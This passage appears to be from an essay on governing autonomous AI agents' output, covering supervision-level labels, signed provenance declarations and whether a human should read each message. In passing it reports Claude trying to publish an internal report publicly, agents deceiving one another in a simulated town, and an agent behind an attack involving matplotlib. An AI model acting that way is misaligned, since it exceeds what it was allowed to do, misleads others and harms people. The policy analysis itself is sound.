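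Both documents set out aims that a model can fail to meet. For example, Claude tried to publish an internal report on a public site, and its agents deceived one another in the simulated town. These two examples are not enough to estimate how often models comply.

An agent could also follow either document closely and still add to a flood of email like the one from iLands, because an honest, polite offer that its operator has authorised is within the agent's scope.

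Asking for help and admitting doubt also work only if someone is there to respond. An agent running at two in the morning may get no answer to its question, and it may record its uncertainty in a log that nobody opens. Researchers could test what agents do in this situation by withholding a necessary fact from an unattended agent and counting how often it waits, publishes a guess, or publishes with a clear warning.

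### Labels for the degree of supervision

Under the EU rule, a text either carries an AI label or doesn't. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of human supervision for web content, which publishers would declare in a format that AI agents and search engines could read.

| Level | How the text was produced | How agents should treat it |
|---|---|---|
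| 0 | AI wrote it, with no human review before publication | Give it the least weight and don't use it as a main source of facts |
| 1 | AI wrote it, and a person reviewed and edited it | Treat it as the minimum standard for a cited source |
| 2 | A person wrote it with help from AI | Treat it like traditional human writing |
| 3 | A person wrote it without AI | Give it the most weight |

The publisher would sign the declaration with a cryptographic key and attach a hash, a short code calculated from the text that would no longer match if anyone altered it. This could expose an agent that rewrites a page after an editor has approved it. Each text would also list its sources and their certificates, so a reader's agent could trace a claim back and detect if it came only from other AI-written pages.

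The weakness is that publishers can lie. Bandara and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that signatures at least make a false declaration traceable. The body that certifies keys could revoke a publisher's key for systematically claiming human review that never happened. But someone would first have to prove that no one had read the articles, which is rarely possible from the text alone. Ranking Level 0 content lower would also give publishers a reason to claim Level 1.

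The levels also combine who wrote a text with who checked it. An AI-written mathematical proof that Lean has verified would be Level 0 if no human had reviewed it. A blogger's careless first draft would be Level 3, even if nobody else had read it. Agents that followed the suggested weights would trust the draft more than the proof. Listing the writer, any human review and any automated checks separately would be more useful.

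### Whether to require a reader for every output

The strongest obligations in these rules apply to particular places or kinds of text. Extending them to everything an agent sends would make someone responsible for each message before it caused harm, and that person could not claim afterwards that the agent had acted alone. A few minutes of reading would have given the operator of the matplotlib agent a chance to stop the attack.

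Requiring operators to read each item would also limit volume, even if they read poorly. An operator who sends 1,440 items a month and spends one minute reading each needs 24 hours, which is a strong reason to send fewer. Economists have proposed a charge on messages, which would work in a similar way but take the sender's money instead of time. The limit disappears if the operator clicks "approve" without reading, since at two seconds each the same items would take 48 minutes.

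One of the main objections to relying on human review is that people often approve what they should reject. A nominal review could even be worse than none, because the EU rule lets a publisher that claims to have reviewed an article leave off the label. Readers would then get less warning about a badly checked article than about an unchecked one.

The other objection is that some useful output, such as the 2:01 a.m. disk warning, can't wait for a person to read it. The European Commission allows for urgent messages. A weather institute, for example, can publish an AI-written storm warning immediately with a label, or without one once an official has approved it. A strict requirement for human review would rule out immediate publication.

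A law could make operators pay for the harm their agents cause, whether or not anyone had read the output, and let them choose between human review, automated checks and lower volume. An operator with good automated checks would then have little reason to pay for a human reviewer who adds nothing. But liability works badly when the operator is anonymous, or when each recipient loses only half a minute and has no reason to sue.

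A requirement that a human read each output is easiest to defend for emails to strangers and posts about named people. The people affected haven't agreed to take part and can rarely recover what they lose, and an operator without time to read every message can send fewer. The requirement is hardest to defend for alerts inside an organisation, where the people who receive false alarms can usually have the agent corrected or switched off.
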